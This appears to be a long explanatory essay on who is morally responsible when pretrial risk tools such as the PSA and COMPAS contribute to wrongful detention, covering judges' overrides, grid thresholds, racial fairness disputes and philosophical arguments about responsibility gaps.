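Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019 by withholding it from the judge in about half of cases. Clerks calculated the scores for everyone but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In all cases the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The county's grid recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag or a score of 5 or 6 on either scale. It would have recommended cash bail for Tobin based on his incorrect score of 5, but a signature bond based on his correct score of 3.

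In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported on 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge granted a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of 948 with it. There were hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what people did after release.

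Although the totals are nearly identical, the judge's decisions shifted somewhat in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to count how often the judge agreed with the grid. Where the grid recommended cash bail, their counts imply that the judge set it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% of the time after seeing it. Where the grid recommended a signature bond, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

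To find out whether these changes were improvements, researchers have to count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can tell from a single case whether bail was needless. But because cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people get signature bonds in one group, more of them must have received needless bail. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in needless bail between the groups without knowing the total in either. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA moved the judge's decisions closer to the grid but made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

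They also asked what would have happened if the grid's recommendation had been final. No real case worked that way, so they could only calculate a range, but the grid clearly did worse. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge set it in about 25%, and this led to more needless bail, especially for defendants who were not white. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final numbers may differ. The small effect on decisions is not unusual, however. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the literature and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

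### Why the studies seem to disagree

The tool does better than most judges in one study and worse than the judge in the other, but both findings can be true. Suppose 100 defendants come to court and 20 of them would offend if released.

| Who decides | Jailed | Jailed needlessly | Released and offend | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Tool, at its own cutoff | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
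| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

This invented tool is better than the judge at telling who is risky. When it may jail only 25 people, it makes fewer mistakes than she does. But the county has set its cutoff so low that it jails 36, and then it makes more. Angelova and colleagues compared the judge with the tool at her own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool at its fixed cutoff. (The studies also differ in the tool, the city and the decision at stake, so the cutoff may not explain everything.)

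The total treats a needless detention and an offence as equally bad, which is a moral choice. If a needless detention counts r times as much as an offence, the judge's total is 12 + 17r and the tool's, at its own cutoff, is 9 + 25r. The judge does better whenever r is above 3/8. A county sets the same kind of ratio when it draws up its grid. In Dane County, the judge did better than the grid if one needless bail order counted at least 0.35 times as much as one new violent arrest, or at least 1.63 times as much as one missed court date. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the grid at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

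Whether an override deserves blame depends on what the judge disagreed with. Suppose she releases a man whom the grid would jail, because she thinks the grid jails too many people. In Dane County she would often have been right. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, a judge who disagreed only about the cutoff would have matched the tool exactly on the economists' measure. But suppose she jails a man with low scores because something about him worries her. She is claiming to know better than the tool how risky he is, and most judges who made such claims in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. To justify the override, she needs a fact that the score leaves out, such as a threat he made to a witness last week.

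A judge may be sincerely confident in her instincts. She never finds out what the people she jailed would have done if released, so experience does little to correct her. But she has less excuse for trusting her instincts if her court has shown her research on their reliability than if nobody had studied it yet.

A judge who follows the tool can also be at fault. A Dane County judge who set cash bail every time the grid recommended it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, and following the recommendation would be a weak defence if she had reason to think the cutoff was too strict. The law professor Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, would prefer courts to usually let the results of well-validated tools dictate the outcome, because he thinks they are likely to be more accurate than judges. He also expects this to cut detention sharply, but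 Dane County shows that the effect would depend on the cutoff. A court that adopted his rule would take away much of the judge's control and therefore much of her blame for following the tool.

### Overrides and race

In Kentucky, a pretrial tool meant to reduce reliance on money bail instead widened the racial gap in release. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and releases did not rise overall. Judges there routinely overrode lenient advice. *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020), a law review article, quotes Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's finding that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The institute's summary also says that Virginia judges who used a risk tool at sentencing punished Black defendants more harshly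 than others with the same score.

Human discretion can also narrow racial gaps. In Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect reduced the racial disparity that an algorithm's scores would have produced. Among defendants equally likely to misbehave, about a third of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied had smaller racial gaps than the tool, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer. In Dane County, the PSA had no substantial effect on the bias against non-white men that Imai and colleagues found in the judge's decisions.

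A judge who follows lenient advice for white defendants but rejects it for Black defendants with the same scores is more clearly at fault than one who merely predicts badly. She cannot blame the tool, because the disparity comes from her overriding its advice. She may not notice the pattern, and judges who do this cannot be identified from the Kentucky figures. Some of the gap could come from judges who override lenient advice for everyone and happen to sit where more defendants are Black. Her court could check by comparing her rulings for Black and white defendants with matching scores and charges. If the gap remains and someone shows it to her, she can no longer claim ignorance.

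### How free the judge is to disagree

Critics of the sole-responsibility account doubt that a judge's power to disagree gives her much real control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily and to stop looking for evidence against it. Green reviewed research on people working with algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies require.

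Recommendations influence bail judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation switches from release to detention, although people just on either side have almost the same score. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations in Kentucky raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%.

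But judges may follow a recommendation without trusting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* mathematically models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, such as a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. A judge's reason for deferring affects what kind of excuse she has. Automation bias distorts what she believes, so it bears on the knowledge condition. A judge who doubts the score but follows it to protect herself knows what she is doing. Like Aristotle's captain, who throws cargo overboard in a storm, she makes a knowing choice under pressure, but she sacrifices another person's liberty rather than cargo.

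Some judges appear to choose when to defer. TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a news report on Esthappan's interviews, describes judges who often deferred to scores when they attributed the charge to poverty or addiction, where a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. They were more sceptical of scores on charges such as rape or domestic violence. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also rejected 54% of detention recommendations. Together, these findings make it hard to believe that automation bias leaves bail judges helpless.

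Lack of time is a better excuse. Judges in that city generally decided from the written report before the hearing, then announced the result over a video link in less than five minutes, usually without asking the defendant anything. Prosecutors were almost never present, and public defenders did little. Nobody in such a court would have told Tobin's judge about the dismissed charge before she decided.

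She can also do only limited checks on the score. She can redo the PSA's sum from the nine answers on the form, but she cannot repeat the database search behind each answer while a defendant waits. She cannot tell from the bench whether people who score a 5 offend as often in her county as they did where researchers built the tool. With COMPAS, she could not redo the sum because the weights are secret.

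### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies this image to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and the operators misread what was happening and shut off the emergency pumps. The headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

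Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot could not work without them, so the crew had to take over, including two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

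Elish points out that US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even as computers have taken over most of the flying. The argument from the judge's legal authority is open to the same objection, because a statute can name the judge as the decider without giving her the time or information to decide well.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Judge Reardon fits in that respect, since Edward French's sister called the judge as responsible as his killers. In other respects the comparison is weak. Elish's pilots had minutes to live and faced many cockpit alarms, some of them misleading, while Reardon had Mims's rap sheets in the packet and no emergency. Critics also attacked the technology, so it did not escape blame. Tobin's judge would fit better if a newspaper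 blamed her for a mistake that nothing in her file hinted at, because she would have had no practical way to catch it.

Green objects more broadly to the laws that put the judge in this position. Lawmakers worried about a risk score can add a clause saying that a human makes the final decision. The clause reassures people even though nobody has shown that the human catches the tool's errors, so it legitimises tools that might otherwise have faced more scrutiny. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who signed the decision. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the tool.

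The evidence from bail courts supports much, but not all, of this. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the tool's results worse, and seeing the PSA did not make the Dane County judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. But letting that judge make the final decision spared some defendants needless bail that the grid would have imposed. The county still has to justify its grid, because a bad recommendation remains bad even when a judge reduces its harm by often ignoring it.

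### What the judge still has to answer for

Someone who thinks judges should answer for these decisions can accept nearly all of this. Having less control reduces how much blame a judge deserves, but she still has to explain what she did. "The report said 5, and I had no reason to doubt it" may be a perfectly good explanation. Tobin is entitled to hear it all the same, and it tells everyone to look at how the 5 got there. (Judges have broad legal immunity from being sued over their rulings, but that limits their liability and does not excuse them from giving reasons.)

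A judge can also be at fault for how she relied on a score, even if someone else made the error in it. Tobin's judge may have a fair excuse for believing there was a pending charge. But she may still deserve some blame for overriding a recommendation of monitored release because of a score of 5, which was not a reason for jail under the tool's own grid.

Suppose the defendant's lawyer would have told the judge that the charge had been dismissed, but she had decided the case before the hearing began, as she does every morning. She would then have caused her own ignorance of the dismissal, and Aristotle would not have accepted it as an excuse. If the chief judge gives her forty cases before lunch, he is partly at fault. But even then she can take a few seconds to ask each lawyer whether anything in the report is wrong, and be willing to change her mind. Reardon did something like this when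 she asked the prosecutor for his position, though it would have been better to ask someone who had checked the rap sheet against the form.

Susienka doubts that letting judges override the algorithm is enough to give defendants what they deserve. She thinks judges will seldom do so under pressure to conform, and that signing off on someone else's conclusion is not the same as taking responsibility for it. Judges in the places studied override more often than she expects. But Susienka's worry still applies to any judge who cannot give her own reasons for keeping Tobin in jail when his lawyer asks.

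The five-minute hearing also becomes a weaker excuse the longer a judge has used the PSA. After three years, she has had plenty of chances outside the courtroom to find out what a score of 5 means in her county and whether anyone audits the forms. She cannot repair the databases, but she can report the errors she sees and ask for better checks. If she asked last spring for pretrial staff to confirm every pending charge with the court clerk, and the county refused to pay for it, the county deserves more blame than she does for Tobin's two lost months.

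## Judging those who build, adopt and operate the tool

A county that refuses to pay for a second check on pending charges has decided, before police arrest Tobin, how many wrong entries it will tolerate. It makes a larger decision of the same kind when it draws up its grid. People who want to shift responsibility away from the judge point to choices like these. Developers and officials make them years before the hearing, and a single choice can affect thousands of defendants.

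### What a threshold decides

The cutoff in a grid reflects a ratio, D / H, between the harm of jail and the harm of the crime it might prevent. If the crime is ten times as bad as the detention, the threshold is D / 10D, or 10%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Here is what that does to 1,000 defendants in an invented county:

| Score | Defendants | Chance of a crime | Crimes if released | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
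|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 2% | 5 | Release | Release |
| 2 | 250 | 4% | 10 | Release | Release |
| 3 | 200 | 8% | 16 | Release | Release |
| 4 | 150 | 12% | 18 | Jail | Release |
| 5 | 100 | 16% | 16 | Jail | Release |
| 6 | 50 | 24% | 12 | Jail | Jail |

The 10% threshold sends 300 people to jail and the 20% threshold sends 50. The difference is the 250 people who score a 4 or a 5, and whether they go to jail depends on how much worse the official considers a crime than a detention. If released, 34 of them would commit a crime and 216 would not. An official who thinks a crime is ten times as bad as a detention weighs 340 units of harm from crime against 250 from jail, and jails them all. One who thinks it is five times as bad weighs 170 against 250 and releases them all. Both read the scores correctly but make different moral choices, and whoever sets the threshold makes that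 choice before the people it affects are arrested. Tobin's correct score of 3 would send him home under either threshold, but his false score of 5 puts him among the 250.

Developers make such choices too. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk, 2021) applies it to predictive tools, drawing on work by Koray Karaca. A developer who trains a model to treat all errors alike still assigns them equal weights, and whoever later decides to use the model accepts those weights. The PSA's developers set the violence flag at four points. A cutoff of three would flag more people who go on to be arrested for violence, but also more people who don't.

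It is hard to say which ratio is right, but Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* asked members of the public to compare being jailed with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. By that last answer, D equals H, so jailing someone for a month to prevent one aggravated assault would be justified only if that person were certain to commit it. No tool comes close to that certainty. In studies of COMPAS, police rearrested only 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. A county would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence.

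Arrest figures miss some crimes, and people may misjudge harms they have only imagined. But even if police made an arrest for only one violent crime in four, the group's monthly risk would be about 10%, and to justify detention the county would still have to consider one such crime as bad as ten separate months in jail. The calculation also gives the defendant's suffering full weight, because the law presumes him innocent. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that current practice gives it less weight without acknowledging this. Someone might defend that discount, but officials who apply it should state that they are doing so.

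### Who fills in the grid

In places that use the PSA, the local policy team decides everything about the grid, including its colours. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) lists the team's usual members, who include judges, lawyers, pretrial staff, police, jail staff, court administrators and people who work with victims. In Thurston County, Washington, the county commissioners and the sheriff's office also had input when the county adopted the tool, according to The JOLT News' *County looks to enhance pretrial system*. APPR's list does not mention anyone who has been in jail awaiting trial, so the people who know most about D depend on defence lawyers to speak for them.

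The team is supposed to fill in each box in the grid with a typical person in mind. At first it has to use success rates from the places where researchers built and tested the PSA, so APPR asks it to commit to checking its own results and adjusting the grid. Teams can also use the grid to make exceptions for particular charges, though APPR warns against making so many that they overshadow the rule.

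New Jersey shows how much the people who write the grid can add to a score. For charges that permit detention, the New Jersey Courts framework recommends against release for anyone who scores 6 on either scale. It recommends the same, whatever the scores, for anyone who already had charges pending from two separate arrests. Certain other charges raise the recommendation by one level. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises against such "bump-ups", and even against colouring boxes red, as New Jersey does, because most people with the highest scores succeed on release.

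Other public bodies set different thresholds for presuming detention. In *Structured Decision-Making*, the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance offers a sample grid that presumes detention only for violent felony charges. The officials who choose the local version of the grid can't attribute such differences to the PSA.

### Many hands and three other barriers

It can be hard to say who is morally responsible for a government decision because so many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, because each approach ignores what individuals did and could have done. Suppose a policy team agrees on a 10% threshold after a long argument. The public defender who pressed for 20% and lost is in a different position from the prosecutor who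 won, even though both names are on the grid.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make the problem worse. She listed four barriers to accountability, one of which is many hands. Another is the habit of treating software errors, or "bugs", as natural hazards for which nobody has to answer. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, although blaming it makes as little sense as blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for the harm it does.

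Nissenbaum returned to the list with Cooper and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They think machine learning has strengthened all four barriers. One team may frame the problem, another may choose the data, and a third may adapt a model that a different company trained. Errors also become easier to excuse, because people expect a statistical model to make some. If developers promise that a program will classify 94% of tumours correctly, they can describe every tumour it misclassifies as part of the expected 6%.

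That excuse has some merit. In the places where researchers tested the PSA, one in ten people with the lowest scores failed on release, so a single such failure does not show that the developers did anything wrong. But they still have to explain why the error rate was acceptable and who would bear the errors.

The barriers are lower for the PSA than for most of the systems Cooper and colleagues have in mind. Because its points are public, a county can't pass off a wrong sum as an unexplained bug. Many hands are still a problem, because the officer, the database and the grid can each contribute to the same detention. COMPAS also raises the ownership barrier, because its weights are secret. Cooper and colleagues do not consider the search for a culprit hopeless, and they describe tracing harm through borrowed models as a technical challenge that people can overcome.

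### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about upstream responsibility began with *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they faced new charges within two years. The article opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and she scored 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted tools and scored 3, although he had previously served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

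Two cases prove little, but COMPAS's overall error rates also differed by race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend.

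Both sides had their figures right. Suppose a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested later | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| **Share of flagged people rearrested** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Share of people not rearrested whom the tool flagged** | **40%** | **10%** |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet a person whom police will not rearrest is four times as likely to get a flag in group A, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found. The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived in 2016, is

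false positive rate = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

where b is the share of the group whom police rearrest, v the share of flagged people whom they rearrest, and s the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged. If v and s are the same for both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too. As *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) restates her result, no imperfect tool can equalise both what a flag means and how often it is wrong unless the groups have the same rearrest rate.

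Police influence b. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 20% and 10%, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as twice as risky. Drug enforcement may produce this kind of disparity. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites studies suggesting that drug use is about equally common across ethnic groups while enforcement falls heavily on African Americans. Police departments are responsible for unequal enforcement whether or not anyone feeds their records into a model, but they don't decide to use arrests as a measure of crime.

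The developer decides what the tool predicts. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of scapegoating because it blamed the disparity on the incompatibility of fairness measures. The accusation seems only half right. Northpointe can't be blamed for failing to satisfy both measures at once, since they are incompatible. But that doesn't explain why it predicted arrests of any kind, when a tool that predicted only violent arrests would leave out drug and low-level offenses that pose little danger to anyone. Since 2016, Northpointe also can't claim to be unaware of the disparity.

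Unequal labels cause most of their harm once a court attaches bail or jail to them, and the court chooses the cutoff. In *What is “Fair”?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra quotes the statistician Richard Berk and his coauthors, who build such tools and say that "stakeholders", not statisticians, should settle the trade-offs. She also reports that Stanford researchers warn against closing the gap ProPublica found by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black ones, because this would violate equal treatment. Legislatures have not settled the matter. New Jersey's law bars the tool from discriminating by race, according to The Fund for New Jersey, but either side of the COMPAS dispute could cite a rule worded that way.

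A court that adopts a tool therefore has to choose a measure of fairness and defend it. It should also examine each kind of error separately, because an overall error rate can hide who benefits. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests that officials may overlook mistaken releases of white defendants but would be unlikely to accept a system that needlessly jailed many of them. A court can test this prediction about incentives by publishing the rates of mistaken release and needless detention for each racial group.

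More recent debate concerns whether the scores are biased even between people with similar records. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed the Broward data, matching or reweighting defendants so that they differed mainly in race. They found that Black defendants received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and Hispanic defendants 5% to 9% higher. They also argue that making a tool fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime. It may only look worse because developers measure accuracy against arrests, which are biased.

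Their estimate strengthens the case against the developer, with two reservations. First, matching can only account for facts in the Broward records, so some of the gap may come from answers to COMPAS's long questionnaire that those records lack. Second, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that models like COMPAS worsen the bias in their training data, but the Broward records they call training data cover people whom COMPAS had already scored. Those records can't show how much of the gap in scores arose when Northpointe built the model.

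Florida's pretrial programmes mostly report using tools other than COMPAS. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a report by the state legislature's research office, found that 22 of 33 programmes used a risk assessment tool in 2024. They reported ten different tools, and COMPAS is not among the nine that the report names. In 11 counties, judges make release decisions without any risk assessment from the programme. A Florida county that keeps a tool with known problems would find it hard to argue that it had no alternative.

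### What developers and counties can say in their defence

The PSA's developers had never heard of Tobin, and they can fairly say that they didn't know about the false entry on his form and couldn't have prevented it. Not knowing him is a weaker excuse for the errors the tool makes when every entry is correct. Researchers used 750,000 cases to build the PSA and another 500,000 to test it, so they had a good idea how often each score would mislead. Similarly, a highway department that raises a speed limit has to take the resulting deaths into account, even though it doesn't know which drivers will die.

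Developers and policy teams have no authority to jail anyone, which is a reason for the judge to answer first for the order itself. But people write recommendations to influence judges, and they succeed, as the drop in releases at the mid-Atlantic city's cutoff showed. An official who chose that cutoff is therefore partly responsible for its effect.

Their best defence is that they published limits on how courts should use the tool. APPR's *Promoting Success* repeats the rule against detention in the grid and states that final decisions rest with judicial officers. A court that ignores such a warning takes on much of the blame. New Jersey's officials could have read APPR's advice before issuing their 2024 framework, and they should have to explain why they rejected it.

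A warning protects its author less when the author expects people to ignore it and could do more. APPR's implementation guide lists the ways it expects counties to go wrong, including misuse of the grid, overreading of the violence flag and poor training. It expressly prohibits changing the PSA's weights, but says only that a properly constructed grid "should not" include detention. If Arnold Ventures can make unaltered weights a condition of using the tool, it could presumably do the same for the grid. Its failure to do so is a smaller fault than New Jersey's decision to recommend detention, and state officials might have responded by choosing another tool. (In *Rodgers v. Christie*, federal courts declined to treat the PSA as a product under New Jersey's liability law, but moral blame doesn't depend on that.)

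A company that keeps its weights secret has a weaker defence than Arnold Ventures. Nobody else can find a mistake in the formula, so the company has more control over whether it is corrected and bears more responsibility if it isn't.

Counties have further duties once they start using a tool. APPR recommends that they validate it locally, before adoption if possible and every one to three years afterwards, to find out whether the scores predict outcomes there and do so equally well for different groups. The Bureau of Justice Assistance also advises officials to track how many defendants fall into each box of the grid and how often judges depart from it. A high override rate means that the judges no longer agree with the grid or that it needs changing. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, which was a clear warning by that standard.

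Given these duties, ignorance excuses a county only for a limited time. In its first month with the PSA, a county can't know how often local people who score a 5 are arrested again. If it still doesn't know six years later because it never commissioned a study, it is to blame for not knowing. A poor county with no analysts has less control over this, and some of its blame should pass to the state if the state required the tool without paying for the checks. But even a poor county can stop recommending detention based on scores it has never tested.

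### The people who enter the data

Unlike everyone else upstream, pretrial officers look into the particular defendant. They have little power over the weights or the grid, but they can see Tobin's court record. If the record showed the dismissal and the officer skipped it, the officer is at fault for the false score. A similar omission may explain why a prison sentence was missing from Lamonte Mims's form. If the court's database still listed Tobin's charge as pending, the officer has a good excuse, but the court clerk may be at fault.

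Software can also put the wrong answer on the form. Some counties pull the nine facts directly from their databases, and APPR warns that a faulty link between systems can have "dire scoring consequences". One programming error could repeat Tobin's false entry for every defendant with a dismissed charge. Counties that write their own scoring software must run 200 test cases before using it, so an official who skips them to meet a launch date is more to blame than the officer who trusts what appears on the screen. Those tests check whether the software scores accurately, but they won't reveal that a clerk recorded a dismissal late or that an officer misread a rap sheet.

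That is why APPR also asks for regular reviews of each officer's work, coaching for those who make mistakes, and checks by an outsider. Its training plan for officers takes five to six hours and includes three practice cases. An officer who had that training and a manageable workload has little excuse for misreading a clear record. If the county skipped the training or gave her twice as many forms as she could check, her supervisors share the blame and may deserve most of it.

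Her duty continues after she sends the report. APPR's guide says that staff who discover an error must correct the record and, where applicable, send the new report to everyone who received the old one. Suppose the officer learns of the dismissal three days after the hearing. If she corrects the database entry but tells nobody, Tobin stays in jail because of a score she knows is wrong, and ignorance no longer excuses her.

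## Asking whether the tool can be responsible, or whether nobody is

Suppose that nobody in Tobin's case was careless. A court dismissed his old charge at 4:30 on a Tuesday and the clerk recorded it within the hour, but the court's database sends new entries to the pretrial office only overnight. Police arrested Tobin that evening. The pretrial officer looked him up at nine, found the charge still listed as pending, and copied it correctly. The next morning, the judge asked whether anyone disputed the report, but neither Tobin nor his new lawyer had heard about the dismissal. The county's grid recommends cash bail for a score of 5, so the judge set a modest amount, which Tobin could not pay.

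Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse. Some people would say the tool is responsible, since the bail followed from its score. Others would say nobody is. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether computers make such cases more common.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The debate began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

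1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets that condition. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, its user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
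4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some of its errors are part of normal operation and not defects.
5. In more and more settings, nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has more information than its operator, or is there precisely because no expert is.

It follows that nobody has enough control over a growing class of harms to be responsible for them. Matthias thought people would not give up these machines, so they would have to deal with this gap in both morality and law. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

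The weak point in Matthias's argument is his inference that makers are not responsible for a particular error if they could not predict it. He considers the reply that makers know how often their machines fail, but dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee. Yet knowing the error rate is enough to make the PSA's developers responsible for accepting it. The same problem affects his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. The program almost never misses a tumour, but as a result it tells more healthy people that they are ill. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. In a bail court, that design would jail more harmless people, and whoever chose it would owe them a justification.

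Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that careful programmers are not to blame, because a weapon that makes its own choices may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer who launched it accepted some risk, as he would have by firing long-range artillery. But unlike a shell, the aircraft picks its own target, and the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Nobody could punish the machine either. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible.

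Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons like this, because even an enemy deserves to have somebody answer for killing him. The principle applies at least as well to bail, since the state has a duty to justify detaining people. If nobody could answer for a score, a court should not jail anyone because of it.

He also thought the problem could remain when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot, for example, may have to trust a computer display that marks an approaching aircraft as hostile. A judge who reads a risk score is in a similar position, though she has minutes instead of seconds to decide, and a PSA report shows her the nine answers behind the score.

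### The retribution gap

The law can often compensate victims without finding anyone to blame. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that legislators could make companies pay regardless of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Punishment is a harder problem. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people who see a harm look for a culprit and want to punish in proportion to guilt. Robots will cause more harm as they do more work, but they lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers will rarely have intended the harm or been grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

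A strict believer in retribution could answer that if nobody deserves punishment, no punishment is missing. Danaher accepts this but worries about how people will react when their desire to punish goes unsatisfied. They might, for example, find a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts.

Most of this gap in bail has little to do with algorithms. Danaher does not think ordinary carelessness is enough for retributive blame, so a pretrial officer who misreads a rap sheet would not deserve it. If a clerk had misread a defendant's paper file in 1975, there would also have been nobody to punish. Danaher also grants that blame may be straightforward to assign for simple rule-following machines with a handful of creators, and the PSA is simpler than any robot he discusses.

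### Four different gaps

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can also arise in three other kinds of responsibility. The pretrial examples below are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Pretrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The overnight delay puts a false charge on Tobin's form, although the clerk, the officer and the judge were all careful |
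| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A judge sets bail because of a high COMPAS score and cannot tell the defendant what made it high |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A reporter asks why the scoring software counted dismissed charges for a year, and the county refers her to a contractor who won't discuss it |
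| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able and willing to do it | The programmer who connects the two databases thinks her job is to keep the connection running, and never asks what happens to charges dismissed in the afternoon |

Closing one gap can leave another open. If the county published its reasons for updating the records only overnight, the public would have an explanation but might still have nobody to blame for Tobin's detention. Active responsibility matters most before anything goes wrong, because a programmer who had asked about afternoon dismissals could have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that some people know their duty but lack the training or the strength to resist pressure. An officer may know she should recheck every pending charge but skip the check because her supervisor wants forty forms by nine.

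Their account of public accountability draws on research into how computers shifted discretion in government offices from the officials who met citizens to the programmers and analysts who turned the law into software. Bail only partly fits this pattern. The judge still meets the defendant and may reject the recommendation, though the people who wrote the grid and the software never appear in her courtroom.

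### What is left of the argument in a bail court

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies also produce responsibility gaps, even without learning machines. For most courts, this is the kind of gap that matters. The PSA does not learn, and its nine factors allow fewer than 2,000 combinations of answers, so the developers could have printed every possible result in advance. Every hearing has a judge, however rushed, so the premise that nobody can supervise the machine fails too.

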